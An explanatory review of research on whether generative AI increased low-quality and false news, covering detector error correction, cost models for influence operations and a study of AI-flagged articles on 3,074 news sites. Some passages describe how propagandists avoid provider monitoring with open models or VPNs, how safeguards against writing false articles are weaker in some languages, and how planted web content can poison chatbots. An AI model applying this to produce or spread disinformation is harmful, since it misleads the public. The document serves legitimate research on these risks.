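# Generative AI and the Supply of Low-Quality and Misleading News Before and After ChatGPT

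## What the question is and how AI-written news is measured

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Researchers had shown by 2019 that such models could write passable news articles, but few people outside the field used them until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a web browser could then generate an article-length text in seconds for almost nothing, and many people expected a large increase in false news. *(Generative) AI and Disinformation* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) describes widespread speculation before the 2024 elections about a flood of AI-generated political content. It reports that AI-generated misinformation and disinformation topped the World Economic Forum's list of short-term risks two years in a row, but also cites researchers who thought the fears were greatly exaggerated. The question is whether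 cheap text generation increased the amount of low-quality or misleading news, which data can help to answer.

### Four quantities

Studies differ in which "amount" they measure. It can be the share of articles that are AI-generated (a language model wrote all or most of the text). It can also be volume, meaning the number of articles published, counting either all of them or only the false ones. Or it can be exposure, meaning how many people see an article or receive its claims through a search engine or chatbot.

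The AI-generated share of articles, the total number of articles, the number of false articles, and readers' exposure to false articles can change independently. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 freelance articles a month, 50 of them false, and readers open each false article 200 times. If the editor replaces 300 of the freelance articles with AI-generated ones that are false at the same rate, the AI-generated share rises from zero to 30%, and nothing else changes. If the editor instead keeps all the freelance articles and adds 300 AI-generated ones, the total number of articles and the number of false ones both rise, but exposure stays the same if nobody opens the additions.

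| | Before | AI text replaces human text | AI text comes on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| AI-generated share | 0% | 30% | 23% |
| False articles | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Openings of false articles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last column has a lower AI-generated share than the one beside it, but it is the only column with more news, including more false news. Ranking the two cases by share alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

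Many studies nonetheless report the share of news that is AI-written, because software can estimate it for millions of articles. Measuring volume requires a complete count of what a site published. Measuring falsehood requires checking claims article by article, and measuring exposure requires traffic data that publishers and platforms mostly keep private.

### Misinformation, unreliable sites and low-quality news

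Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the publisher's intent. Disinformation is the subset published with intent to deceive. The European Commission, on its *online disinformation* page, limits "misinformation" to content that people share without harmful intent. It counts content spread for economic gain as disinformation, which would cover a site owner who runs false stories for advertising money and doesn't care whether anyone believes them. The 150 academics who answered *A survey of expert views on misinformation* defined misinformation as false and misleading information but disagreed about how much intent matters. The broad definition is the practical one for counting articles because a publisher's intent is rarely visible in the text.

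Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what appears online, so researchers often rate whole sites instead. An unreliable site is a news site that a rating list classes as regularly publishing false content, though the lists' criteria may cover more than falsehood. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes how the company's journalists score sites out of 100 on nine pass-or-fail tests and rate those below 60 "unreliable". The test for false content is worth 22 points. A site that passes it and fails only the tests for responsible reporting, corrections and separating news from opinion scores 57, so it is still rated unreliable.

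Expert ratings of news sites are more consistent for ranking sites than for counting bad ones. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings and found that they mostly agree on which sites are better than which. The number of bad sites varies much more. On a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the sites rated by one group of fact-checkers fall below a cut-off of 0.60, against 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two rated different sites. Lin and colleagues also point out that low-rated sites often reprint accurate copy from agencies such as the Associated Press. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the word "misinformation", criticises the widespread habit of treating everything from an unreliable source as untrue. More articles on unreliable sites will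 usually mean more false articles, but only if the share that is false has not fallen.

"Low-quality news" is a looser term. It covers reporting, much of it true, that falls short of ordinary journalistic standards because it is thin, unsourced, copied from elsewhere or never corrected.

An article can be AI-generated without fitting any of these labels. A company earnings report that a model drafted and an editor checked may be accurate, and people have always been able to invent stories without software. Under NewsGuard's criteria, a site that publishes AI-generated content can still pass the test for responsible reporting if it has adequate oversight to prevent egregious errors. It can fail if it publishes such content without disclosure or adequate oversight and egregious errors result.

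### Cheap and automated news before ChatGPT

Content farms existed before language models. In the late 2000s, companies such as Demand Media paid freelancers small sums to write large numbers of articles on whatever people were searching for online, and earned money from the ads alongside them. AI content farms use the same business model without most of the wage costs. They publish large amounts of AI-generated text without disclosing it, and pass it off as the work of human journalists.

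Newsrooms automated their routine reports, usually with templates. A person writes the sentences once, leaving gaps, and a program fills them from a data feed of closing prices, match scores or earthquake magnitudes. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023), a study of 3,074 news sites, cites 2019 press coverage reporting that Bloomberg's system, Cyborg, had a part in nearly a third of the company's articles. The Associated Press, the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times, according to the same coverage, used similar services for subjects ranging from minor league baseball to earthquakes. Templates work only with structured data, but a language model can produce a fluent article about a war or a vaccine with no data at all.

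This history complicates any count that starts before November 2022. Hanley and Durumeric class an article as synthetic if a language model "and other automated software" largely generated it, so a templated market report can count and the starting level is not zero. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, widen the definition in a different way by including text that a person wrote and a language model revised.

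### How a detector works

A detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Visokay and colleagues used two. Pangram is a classifier that its developers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars needs no labelled examples and instead uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words of a text are according to a language model. Models tend to choose probable words, so text with unusually low perplexity is more likely to be machine-written. Because text on some subjects is harder to predict, Binoculars compares the perplexity with a baseline from a second model.

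Either way, the detector outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a text is flagged. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of AI-generated texts that it correctly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so the detector wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-generated ones.

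Both numbers depend on the texts as well as the detector. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. People writing in a second language often use common words and familiar constructions, which gives their text low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to 11.6%, so the detectors were more likely to classify the essays as human after this edit. These were early detectors, but a milder form of the problem persists. Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's open model to a 1% false positive rate on a benchmark of human-written English text, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, which contained hardly any AI text. It flagged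 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, apparently because it was reacting to site templates.

AI-generated text seems to be easier to detect in news. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested three detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, before the GPT models existed. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.04% of them, the commercial detector GPTZero 0.12%, and FastDetect-GPT almost 3%. The study then counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of the three detectors agreed, which reduces false alarms but misses more AI-generated articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) gives two published false positive rates for Pangram's commercial detector, about 0.001% on news text and 0.08% in a separate evaluation. Both rates are very low, but the second is about eighty times the first. Pangram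 also labels some articles "mixed", which means that parts of the text look machine-written but doesn't show whether a model drafted, translated or polished them.

### Correcting the count

Prevalence is the true share of texts in a collection that are AI-generated, as opposed to the share that a detector flags. Flags come from two places, AI-generated texts that the detector catches and human-written texts that it flags by mistake:

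flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it applies unchanged to text. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate and 70% sensitivity flags 200 of 10,000 articles, or 2%. The corrected estimate of prevalence is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or about 1.45%. That means about 145 articles are AI-generated, of which the detector caught about 101 and missed 44. The other 99 or so flags fell on human-written articles. The estimate for the whole collection is therefore tolerable, but any particular flagged article has only about a 50% chance of being AI-generated.

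That last figure depends heavily on how common AI text is. Schnell gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. The share of flagged essays that are actually AI-generated is only about 16% when 1% of all essays are AI-generated, but rises to 95% when half are.

When AI text is rare, the estimate depends mainly on the false positive rate. In the example, a rate of 0.5% instead of 1% would put prevalence at 2.2%, and a rate of 1.5% would put it at 0.7%. At 2% the estimate is zero, and above that it is negative. Raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% has a much smaller effect, lowering the estimate from 1.45% to 1.1%. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) treat an impossible result as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the sample, and they stress that error rates must come from material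 like that under study. In their example, a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the false positive rate was based on only 32 people.

Detection errors also affect trends. If the flagged share in the news example doubles from 2% to 4% and the error rates stay the same, prevalence triples from 1.45% to 4.35%. Constant false positives cancel out when a rise is measured in percentage points, but not when it is expressed as a ratio, such as "doubled" or "up fivefold".

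### Comparing before and after

An interrupted time series takes repeated measurements from before an event, projects their trend past it, and measures how far the actual data depart from the projection. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use as an example the Italian smoking ban of January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11% below the expected level. The departure can be a sudden jump, a change of slope or both, and analysts should decide which they expect before looking at the data, because choosing afterwards makes chance findings more likely. With ChatGPT a change of slope is plausible, because publishers did not all adopt it at once. The method can show that something changed at about the right time, beyond what the earlier trend would have produced,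 but it cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of whatever else happened to news publishing in the same months. Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation*, add that a change in how the data are measured during the study will also bias the result. Detectors carry this risk, because one that recognises ChatGPT's prose better than older machine text would register a jump after November 2022 even if the prevalence of machine-written news had not changed.

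A difference-in-differences comparison measures how much more a group affected by an event changed than a group that was not affected. Say an outlet adopts a language model and goes from 100 articles a week to 150, while similar outlets without one go from 100 to 120. The estimated effect of the model is 30 articles, not 50, on the assumption that the outlet would otherwise have grown by 20 like the rest. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, which Haber and colleagues regard as a minimum requirement, but not whether they would have continued to do so. Outlets choose whether to adopt a model, and those already about to expand may be the most likely to adopt one. The release of ChatGPT is even harder to study this way because nearly everyone could use it at once. The comparison group has to be publishers who had less use for it, and if some of them used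 it too, the estimated effect will usually be too small.

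## Why cheaper text might, or might not, produce more false news

Language models should let publishers put out more false news if the cost of writing was holding them back. If publishers instead lacked willing readers, cheaper text should make little difference to what people see. Two papers set out these positions as predictions in 2023, before there was much evidence for either.

### What a language model saves a propagandist

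*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models the cost of writing for influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts. Its unit is a short social media post, though the same equations can describe news articles. The model covers only writing, not running the accounts or finding an audience, which cost some operations more than the text does.

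The first input is the cost of a human-written post, which is the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour. Public data on this is scarce, so Musser used press reports about Russian operations. These implied pay of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of about 44 cents a post. The second input is how much faster a person can prompt a model and check its output than write from scratch. Nobody had measured this for propaganda, so Musser assumes a speed-up of between 2 and 10 times, based on studies of programmers who used AI to suggest code. The third is the usable share, the proportion of outputs good enough to post after a light edit. The fee for running the model, about a cent a post at 2023 prices, is small compared with wages.

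Because the reviewer has to check the rejects as well, the cost of each usable text is the cost of one output divided by the usable share. A model saves money when

(review cost + model fee) / usable share < cost of human writing

In a hypothetical case, an article costs $20 to write by hand and a generated draft costs $5 to review, with a generation fee small enough to ignore. If one draft in four is usable, the publisher pays for four reviews per published article, which comes to $20, and breaks even. If half the drafts are usable, each article costs $10. If only one in five is usable, each costs $25, and hiring a writer is cheaper. The break-even share of usable drafts is the review cost divided by the writing cost.

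Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of the inputs. The break-even share averaged 25%, with 95% of the results between 12% and 51%, and almost all of the spread came from uncertainty about how fast people can review the model's output. That share is low compared with what models have achieved. In an experiment that the paper cites, GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 articles making the same claims as known propaganda, and only two missed the point. A model with a usable share of 75% would cut the cost of each post by about two-thirds and save roughly $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

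These savings assume that a person checks everything, which sets a minimum cost. In the invented example, an article costs at least $5 even if every draft is usable, so a fixed budget buys at most four times as many articles. A publisher who skips the review pays only the fee. On Musser's averages, that lowers the cost of a post from 44 cents to about 1 cent. In 2023 Musser expected few operations to do this, except those that aim only to distract people and don't need good posts. A site funded by advertising may care just as little about quality, and in that case the publishers who check least save the most.

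Lower costs need not lead to more text, however. The savings in Musser's model are for a campaign of fixed length, and a propagandist could publish the same amount as before and keep the money. Predicting a flood of false news from the model requires the further assumption that producers will spend their savings on more articles.

### Monitoring, open models and early adopters

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser assumed that a propagandist loses between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time with each closure. If the only alternative is writing by hand, the company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to remove all incentive to use a model whose outputs are usable 75% of the time.

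Open models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, greatly weaken this control. A propagandist will put up with monitoring only until it costs more than switching to the open model. If the open model is 90% as good, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign, compared with up to about $3.5 million without an open model. Open models also give governments little reason to train their own models. In one of the paper's scenarios, a propagandist can adapt an open model for $600, and training a better one for $4.6 million pays off only after about 410 million posts.

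Factors other than cost also affect who adopts language models first. Musser expected private firms that sell disinformation to clients to adopt them sooner than government departments, where officials may gain nothing from saving money and could lose standing if their staff shrinks. The paper also suggests that propagandists may choose a convenient tool over the cheapest one, and at least one later case fits that suggestion. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the Council on Foreign Relations describes people in Russia who logged in to ChatGPT through virtual private networks to write posts for Western platforms, until OpenAI exposed them. But a company can expose only the users of its own models, so cases like this can't show how many operations chose open models.

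*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which Musser co-wrote, made a broader prediction. According to OpenAI's summary, lower costs could allow new actors to run influence operations. Musser's cost model directly implies savings for existing producers, but not the arrival of new ones.

### The argument that demand is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They address three of these fears: that there will be more misinformation, that it will be better made, and that producers will tailor it to individuals.

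On quantity, they argue that misinformation was already abundant before ChatGPT. It was cheap to produce and, unlike much good journalism, rarely behind a paywall. Yet the average internet user saw very little of it, and a small group of very active users accounted for most of the consumption. These users had low trust in institutions and strong partisan views, but no special access to false stories. So anyone who wants misinformation can probably find it already, especially since one false story serves about as well as another if it supports the same broad narrative. Attention is also limited, and a new article has to compete with everything else a person could read. Extra supply should therefore have little effect on how much misinformation people consume.

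This conclusion concerns exposure rather than volume. Abundant misinformation does not necessarily satisfy demand, because it can be plentiful overall but scarce in a particular language or on a particular subject. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

On quality, they point out that producers of misinformation could already have made it look more professional and often chose not to, perhaps because polish can make a story less accessible or seem less authentic. Most people would not see the improvement anyway, and reliable outlets can use the same tools. They argue that misleading content is so rare that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to outweigh the gain in reliable content. Suppose, for example, that a person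 reads 100 reliable articles a month and 5 misleading ones. A 10% gain in the appeal of reliable news adds 10 articles, and misleading news would need a 200% gain to add as many. This ratio only compares the two increases, so it doesn't rule out a rise in the amount of misleading news people read. If both kinds gained 10%, this person would read more of both.

One argument about personalisation is that language models make tailored messages cheaper to write but not to deliver. Targeted political advertising has had small and inconsistent effects, and in 2023 the models had little information about individual readers. This argument matters less for news sites, which mostly show everyone the same article.

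Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they still argue that demand limits the spread of false news, and they report that the predicted effects on elections did not appear. They cite Meta's figure that less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during those elections was AI-generated. This is weaker evidence for text than for images, because fact-checkers can rarely tell from a written claim whether AI wrote it.

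They now assume that cheaper high-quality content helps producers of misinformation more than it helps newsrooms, which have reputations to protect and can already afford good work. They still think this makes little difference, because crude fakes are good enough for the people who want them and readers judge a story more by its source than by how polished it is. But they accept that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect in "data voids", where little other information is available.

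### Where extra supply could still matter

Small languages may be especially prone to data voids. Of more than 7,000 living languages, only about a hundred have a meaningful presence in the data used to train AI systems, according to the MULTIDISIN project's policy report. Safeguards can also be weaker outside English. In *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected 440 false claims from eight regions and asked models to write articles about them in eight languages. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, complied with 68% of the requests based on American claims when the prompt was in English. In Nepali it complied with at least 97%, whichever region the claims came from. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which usually refused more often in Igbo than in English.

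Khan and colleagues measured whether the models complied, not the quality of the articles or whether anyone would read them. If a model writes clumsy Igbo, only a small share of its articles is usable, which makes it less attractive under the cost model. The effect of cheaper text on false news should be greatest in languages that models write well but that have few news outlets and fact-checkers.

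Advertising gives publishers a reason to produce articles that very few people read. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a site earns $5 for every thousand views. An article that costs $20 to write needs 4,000 views to pay for itself. One produced by a model and a reviewer for $5 needs 1,000, and an unreviewed one generated for five cents needs only 10. Thousands of articles that would once have lost money become worth publishing, even if demand for them hasn't changed. This is compatible with the demand limit, since the same readers may spread themselves over more pages. The owner wants clicks, whether the stories are true or false, and publishes false ones either because invented stories attract clicks or because nobody checked the text.

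The limit on human attention does not apply to machines. A search engine or a chatbot can process far more pages than any person, so an article that nobody opens may still reach people if a chatbot draws on it for an answer. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* lists the "poisoning" of language models among the long-term consequences of influence campaigns, and NewsGuard's tests, as reported by The Decoder, suggest that chatbots became more likely to repeat false claims once they could search the web. Demand still plays some part, because a person has to ask a question to which the false article is relevant, and the risk is highest where the chatbot can find little else on the subject.

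### The indirect route through journalism

The discussion so far has treated the demand for misinformation as fixed. *Breaking the News* (Mattis and de Vreese, 2025) describes how AI could change that demand, even without producing new false articles, by weakening the organisations that supply accurate news. The paper reviews 127 publications on generative AI in journalism and identifies four risks: newsrooms could lose control over editorial decisions, the quality of their work could fall, their finances could worsen, and their audiences could trust them less.

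Several of these risks reinforce each other. Chatbots and AI summaries answer questions that readers used to take to news sites, which cuts the sites' income. The reporters who remain have more dubious material to check, and some take shortcuts. Mattis and de Vreese cite research in which journalists published ChatGPT's articles with only very minor edits. Labelling AI-assisted articles does not easily solve the problem, because readers tend to trust an article less when they see the label. "Pink slime" sites, which imitate local newspapers for money or political advantage, can also move into places that have lost their real ones and compete with the struggling outlets nearby.

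If this happens, it undermines the demand-limit argument by changing the conditions that argument relies on. Simon, Altay and Mercier credit the rarity of misinformation in wealthy democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals, and they identify low trust in institutions as one of the traits that lead people to seek out misinformation. Fewer reporters and less trust could therefore create new demand. These effects are still mostly hypothetical. Mattis and de Vreese write that many of the risks are only beginning to materialise, and Simon and Altay find it plausible that chatbots will crowd out news but say nobody has yet shown it. The effect would also be slow, so a study comparing the months before and after ChatGPT's release would probably miss it.

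### Predictions

If the cost argument is right, the number of articles should rise, most steeply among publishers who skip review and need only a little income from each article. If convenience matters as much as Musser suspected, the rise should follow the release of ChatGPT, even though the capability was not new. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to developers without a waiting list a year earlier. The demand-limit argument does not depend on whether volume rises, so a flat number of articles would be evidence against only the cost argument.

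Both sides expect the first adopters of generative AI to be those with little reputation to lose. Musser expects commercial disinformation firms to adopt it before state bureaucracies do. Simon and Altay expect established newsrooms to hold back because readers would punish them for errors. The two sides disagree about newcomers. Lower costs should bring in publishers who could not previously afford writers, but most of them will find no audience if demand is already met.

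The demand-limit argument predicts that exposure will change little in wealthy democracies, with the same small group still reading most of the misinformation. Musser's model leaves out distribution, so it makes no prediction about exposure. Ten times as many false articles with the same total readership would be consistent with both papers. A rise in readership among people who had not been looking for such stories would count against the demand-limit argument.

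## Articles on 3,074 news sites from January 2022 to May 2023

Testing the predictions about volume and early adopters requires data on the same publishers before and after ChatGPT's release. The most direct comparison is *Machine-Made Media*, in which Hanley and Durumeric ran a detector over 15.46 million English-language articles. They posted the first version in May 2023 and revised it several times before its publication a year later. The figures below come from the final version unless stated otherwise.

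### The sites and the detector

Hanley and Durumeric took their list of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, and from earlier research. The list has 2,015 mainstream sites, such as Reuters, CNN and Fox News, and 1,059 unreliable ones, such as Breitbart, the Gateway Pundit and the Daily Mail. From 1 January 2022 to 1 May 2023, their software checked each site's home page and news feed every day and saved any new articles. Collection began eleven months before ChatGPT came out, so they did not have to rely on archives, which might be missing some articles, for the period before its release. They dropped articles under 1,000 characters (about 140 words) because detectors are unreliable on short texts. That left 12.06 million articles from mainstream sites and 3.39 million from unreliable ones.

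The detector is based on DeBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text rather than writing it. Hanley and Durumeric trained it on 33,446 human-written articles, nearly all from 2018, and on articles generated by 19 models. Most of these models were older than ChatGPT, but one was a version of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT. This version generated 3,516 articles, each continuing the first ten words of a real news story.

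Publishers may edit machine-generated articles, so the training data also included altered machine text. In some articles, Hanley and Durumeric blanked out five-word runs until at least a quarter of the text was gone, then used a second model to fill the gaps. They reworded others with a paraphrasing model. The detector takes in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it classifies a long article by its opening.

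The detector gives each article a score between 0 and 1. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 5.8% of 10,000 newspaper and magazine-style articles from 2015, far too many for a study of something rare. So Hanley and Durumeric raised the threshold to 0.98, which cut the false positive rate on those articles to about 1%.

The stricter threshold lowers the detector's sensitivity by an amount that depends on how the machine text was made. On the six main test collections, the detector still caught 97.2% of machine-written articles. On 1,000 real news articles that ChatGPT had rewritten in its own words, sensitivity fell from 82.0% to 63.9%. The 63.9% figure may be closer to real use, since rewording another outlet's story is an easy way to fill a cheap news site.

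### The rise in flagged articles

Between January 2022 and May 2023, the average share of articles the detector flagged rose from 0.39% to 2.22% on unreliable sites and from 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream ones. The share on unreliable sites went from less than half the mainstream share to more than one and a half times it. Hanley and Durumeric report relative increases of 474% for unreliable sites and 57.3% for mainstream ones.

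In January 2022, the detector flagged less than 1% of articles in each group as AI-generated. Its measured false positive rate is 1%, so it should have flagged more than that even if none of the articles were AI-generated. Its actual false positive rate on these sites must therefore have been below 1%. On unreliable sites, it could have been anywhere from zero to not much above 0.39%.

The table corrects the unreliable sites' figures for false positives and missed articles, using the 63.9% sensitivity measured on ChatGPT rewrites.

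| Assumed false positive rate | AI-generated share, January 2022 | AI-generated share, end of study | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61% | 3.47% | 469% | 2.9 |
| 0.2% | 0.30% | 3.17% | 963% | 2.9 |
| 0.35% | 0.06% | 2.94% | about 4,600% | 2.9 |
| 0.39% | 0% | 2.88% | undefined | 2.9 |
| 1% | −0.97% | 1.94% | meaningless | 2.9 |

Depending on the false positive rate, the relative rise on unreliable sites could be almost any number from 469% upwards, but the rise in percentage points barely changes. The rise in points depends on the detector's sensitivity, and would be 1.9 points if the detector caught 97.2% of AI-generated articles. The false positive rate also affects the comparison between the two groups. If it was 0.8% on mainstream sites, their AI-generated share rose by about 640%, which could be more than the rise on unreliable sites. In percentage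 points, the flagged share rose more than three times as much on unreliable sites, and a constant error rate cannot produce that difference.

Error rates that shifted over time could still distort the change in percentage points. False positives could explain the whole rise on unreliable sites only if their rate increased from at most 0.39% to about 2.2%. Mainstream sites provide a partial check. The flagged share there rose by only half a point, whereas a general change in how people write news should have increased false positives on those sites too. This check would not detect a change specific to unreliable sites, such as a new mix of subjects.

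The estimates depend heavily on the threshold. In an early version of the paper, before adopting the 0.98 threshold, Hanley and Durumeric estimated that the flagged share on unreliable sites rose from 3.6% in January 2022 to 16.2% by the spring of 2023, while the mainstream share rose from 9.4% to 16.8%. These shares are many times larger than the final ones. The stricter threshold probably removed many false positives, but the rise on unreliable sites also shrank, from more than 12 percentage points to less than 2.

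The measured loss of sensitivity is much too small to explain that. Many of the additional articles in 2023 must have scored above the first version's threshold but below the last version's. They could be AI-generated articles that people had edited, which would make the final estimate too low, or human-written articles that resembled machine text. Hanley and Durumeric had also retrained the detector and begun removing boilerplate from the pages, so the threshold may not be the only cause. An interim version, which already used the 0.98 threshold but divided the sites slightly differently, gives increases of 457% and 55.4%, close to the final result. The findings are therefore stable at that threshold, but the size of the increase is more uncertain than the correction table suggests.

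### Small sites and a few heavy users

The increase was largest on the sites with the fewest visitors. Hanley and Durumeric sorted sites by popularity rank among users of Google's Chrome browser. In the table, "rise" is the change in the flagged share over the whole study and "jump" is the estimated immediate change after ChatGPT's release, both in percentage points. An asterisk marks a jump statistically significant at the 0.1% level.

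| Popularity rank | Unreliable sites | Rise | Jump | Mainstream sites | Rise | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.10* | 114 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 63 | 1.77 | 0.10 | 448 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 195 | 1.38 | 0.41* | 969 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 406 | 1.55 | 0.12 | 396 | 0.14 | 0.19* |
| Beyond 10 million | 384 | 3.42 | 1.68* | 88 | 2.13 | 0.79* |
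| All | 1,059 | 1.85 | 0.50* | 2,015 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

Differences in popularity explain part of the gap between the two groups. Sites ranked beyond 10 million make up 36% of the unreliable group but only 4% of the mainstream one. A rough reweighting of the mainstream group to match the unreliable group's popularity mix removes about 30% of the gap. Within every popularity bracket, the flagged share still rose more on unreliable sites. This fits the expectation that publishers with little reputation to lose would adopt language models first, though the share also rose much more on small mainstream sites than on large ones.

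Most unreliable sites had no flagged articles. The number with at least one in a month rose from 110 (10.4%) in January 2022 to 179 (16.9%) in April 2023, which leaves 880 with none. Unreliable sites that used automation also came to use it much more heavily. The April 2023 average of 2.22% across all unreliable sites implies that the detector flagged about 13% of articles on the 179 sites, up from about 4% on the equivalent sites in January 2022.

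On mainstream sites, the same calculation gives about 2.5% at the start and 3% at the end. The increase came mainly from a rise in the number of sites with at least one flagged article, from 697 to 940. But this count is sensitive to false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a site that publishes 500 human-written articles a month has a more than 90% chance of having at least one flagged by mistake.

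The group figures are averages of each site's share, so a site with 20 articles a month counts as much as one with 2,000. If seven unreliable sites went from no AI-generated articles to 75%, the group average would rise by half a point, as much as the estimated jump. Hanley and Durumeric attribute the dip in the flagged share between February and March 2023 largely to a handful of unreliable sites, including foreignpolicyi.org and prophecynewswatch.com, that had driven the earlier increase and then cut back sharply.

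The sites with the highest shares of flagged articles also raise doubts about what the detector recognised. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, the highest share was 42.5%, at OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in American politics. Its subject tends to produce repetitive text full of numbers. In April 2023 three of the top four sites were Chinese state outlets publishing in English: China.org.cn, the Global Times and the Beijing Review. Detectors have wrongly flagged non-native English before, and machine translation might also trigger them. Neither would easily explain why the share at China.org.cn rose from 16.3% to 34.9%.

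### The weeks after ChatGPT's release

Comparing the first and last months cannot show when the increase happened, so Hanley and Durumeric ran an interrupted time series analysis. They used an ARIMA model, a standard forecasting method that predicts each value in a series from recent values and recent forecasting errors.

After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles flagged on unreliable sites jumped 0.50 points above the forecast. The largest jump, 1.68 points, was on the least visited unreliable sites. The jump for mainstream sites as a group was only 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from chance, but the jumps in the two least popular mainstream brackets were statistically significant.

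The jump on unreliable sites is about a quarter of their total rise. The slope also became steeper, by 0.006 points per time step. If the step is a day, as the daily collection suggests, this adds about 0.9 points by 1 May 2023, or roughly half the rise. Gradual adoption would produce an increase like this, which comes mostly from a change in slope.

The timing supports a link with ChatGPT, and the flat result for large mainstream sites makes some other explanations less likely. A seasonal change in news writing, for example, should have appeared on those sites too. But the "before" period covers only eleven months and no December, so the model had no data on what normally happens at that time of year. Hanley and Durumeric state that the analysis is not causal. Few unreliable sites had any flagged articles, so decisions by a few owners in December 2022 could also account for much of the jump,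 whether or not ChatGPT prompted them.

### Subjects

Hanley and Durumeric trained a second classifier to sort articles into eight subjects, then compared the subjects of flagged articles with those of the rest. On unreliable sites, the odds that an article was about health were 2.06 times as high for flagged articles as for the others. Science and world affairs were also overrepresented among flagged articles, with odds ratios of 1.58 and 1.56, while sport and technology were underrepresented, at 0.23 and 0.21. Examples of flagged articles included ones about COVID-19 vaccines and the love life of the singer Ed Sheeran.

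On mainstream sites, business news had the highest ratio, 1.53, which fits the long use of templates for market reports. One of the paper's examples is a Reuters story about share prices falling after the Federal Reserve published meeting minutes. The paper's only evidence that software wrote the story is the detector's score, and a reporter could have written a very similar paragraph.

The subjects are a reason to take the rise on unreliable sites seriously, since errors about vaccines or wars can do more harm than errors about sport, but they are weak evidence of motive. When Hanley and Durumeric grouped articles by topic in the early version, they found that the least visited unreliable sites were publishing flagged articles in March 2023 that promoted dating opportunities and payday loans. The owners of such pages probably want money rather than political influence.

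### Chatbot error messages

To check the detector, Hanley and Durumeric searched the articles for phrases that ChatGPT often produces when it refuses a request or explains its limits, such as "as an AI language model" and "I cannot complete this prompt". NewsGuard had used the same list to find AI-written sites. The search found 570 articles on 280 sites, rising from almost none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. Hanley and Durumeric treat this rise, which resembles the one the detector found, as confirmation that AI-generated news had increased.

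The sites with the most matches make that reading doubtful. Forbes had 32, the Daily Mail 29, Fair Observer 19, and The Register and Patheos 13 each. Publications like these were writing about ChatGPT at the time, and journalists who write about a chatbot quote it. The Register, which covers the technology industry, published *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* in 2023.

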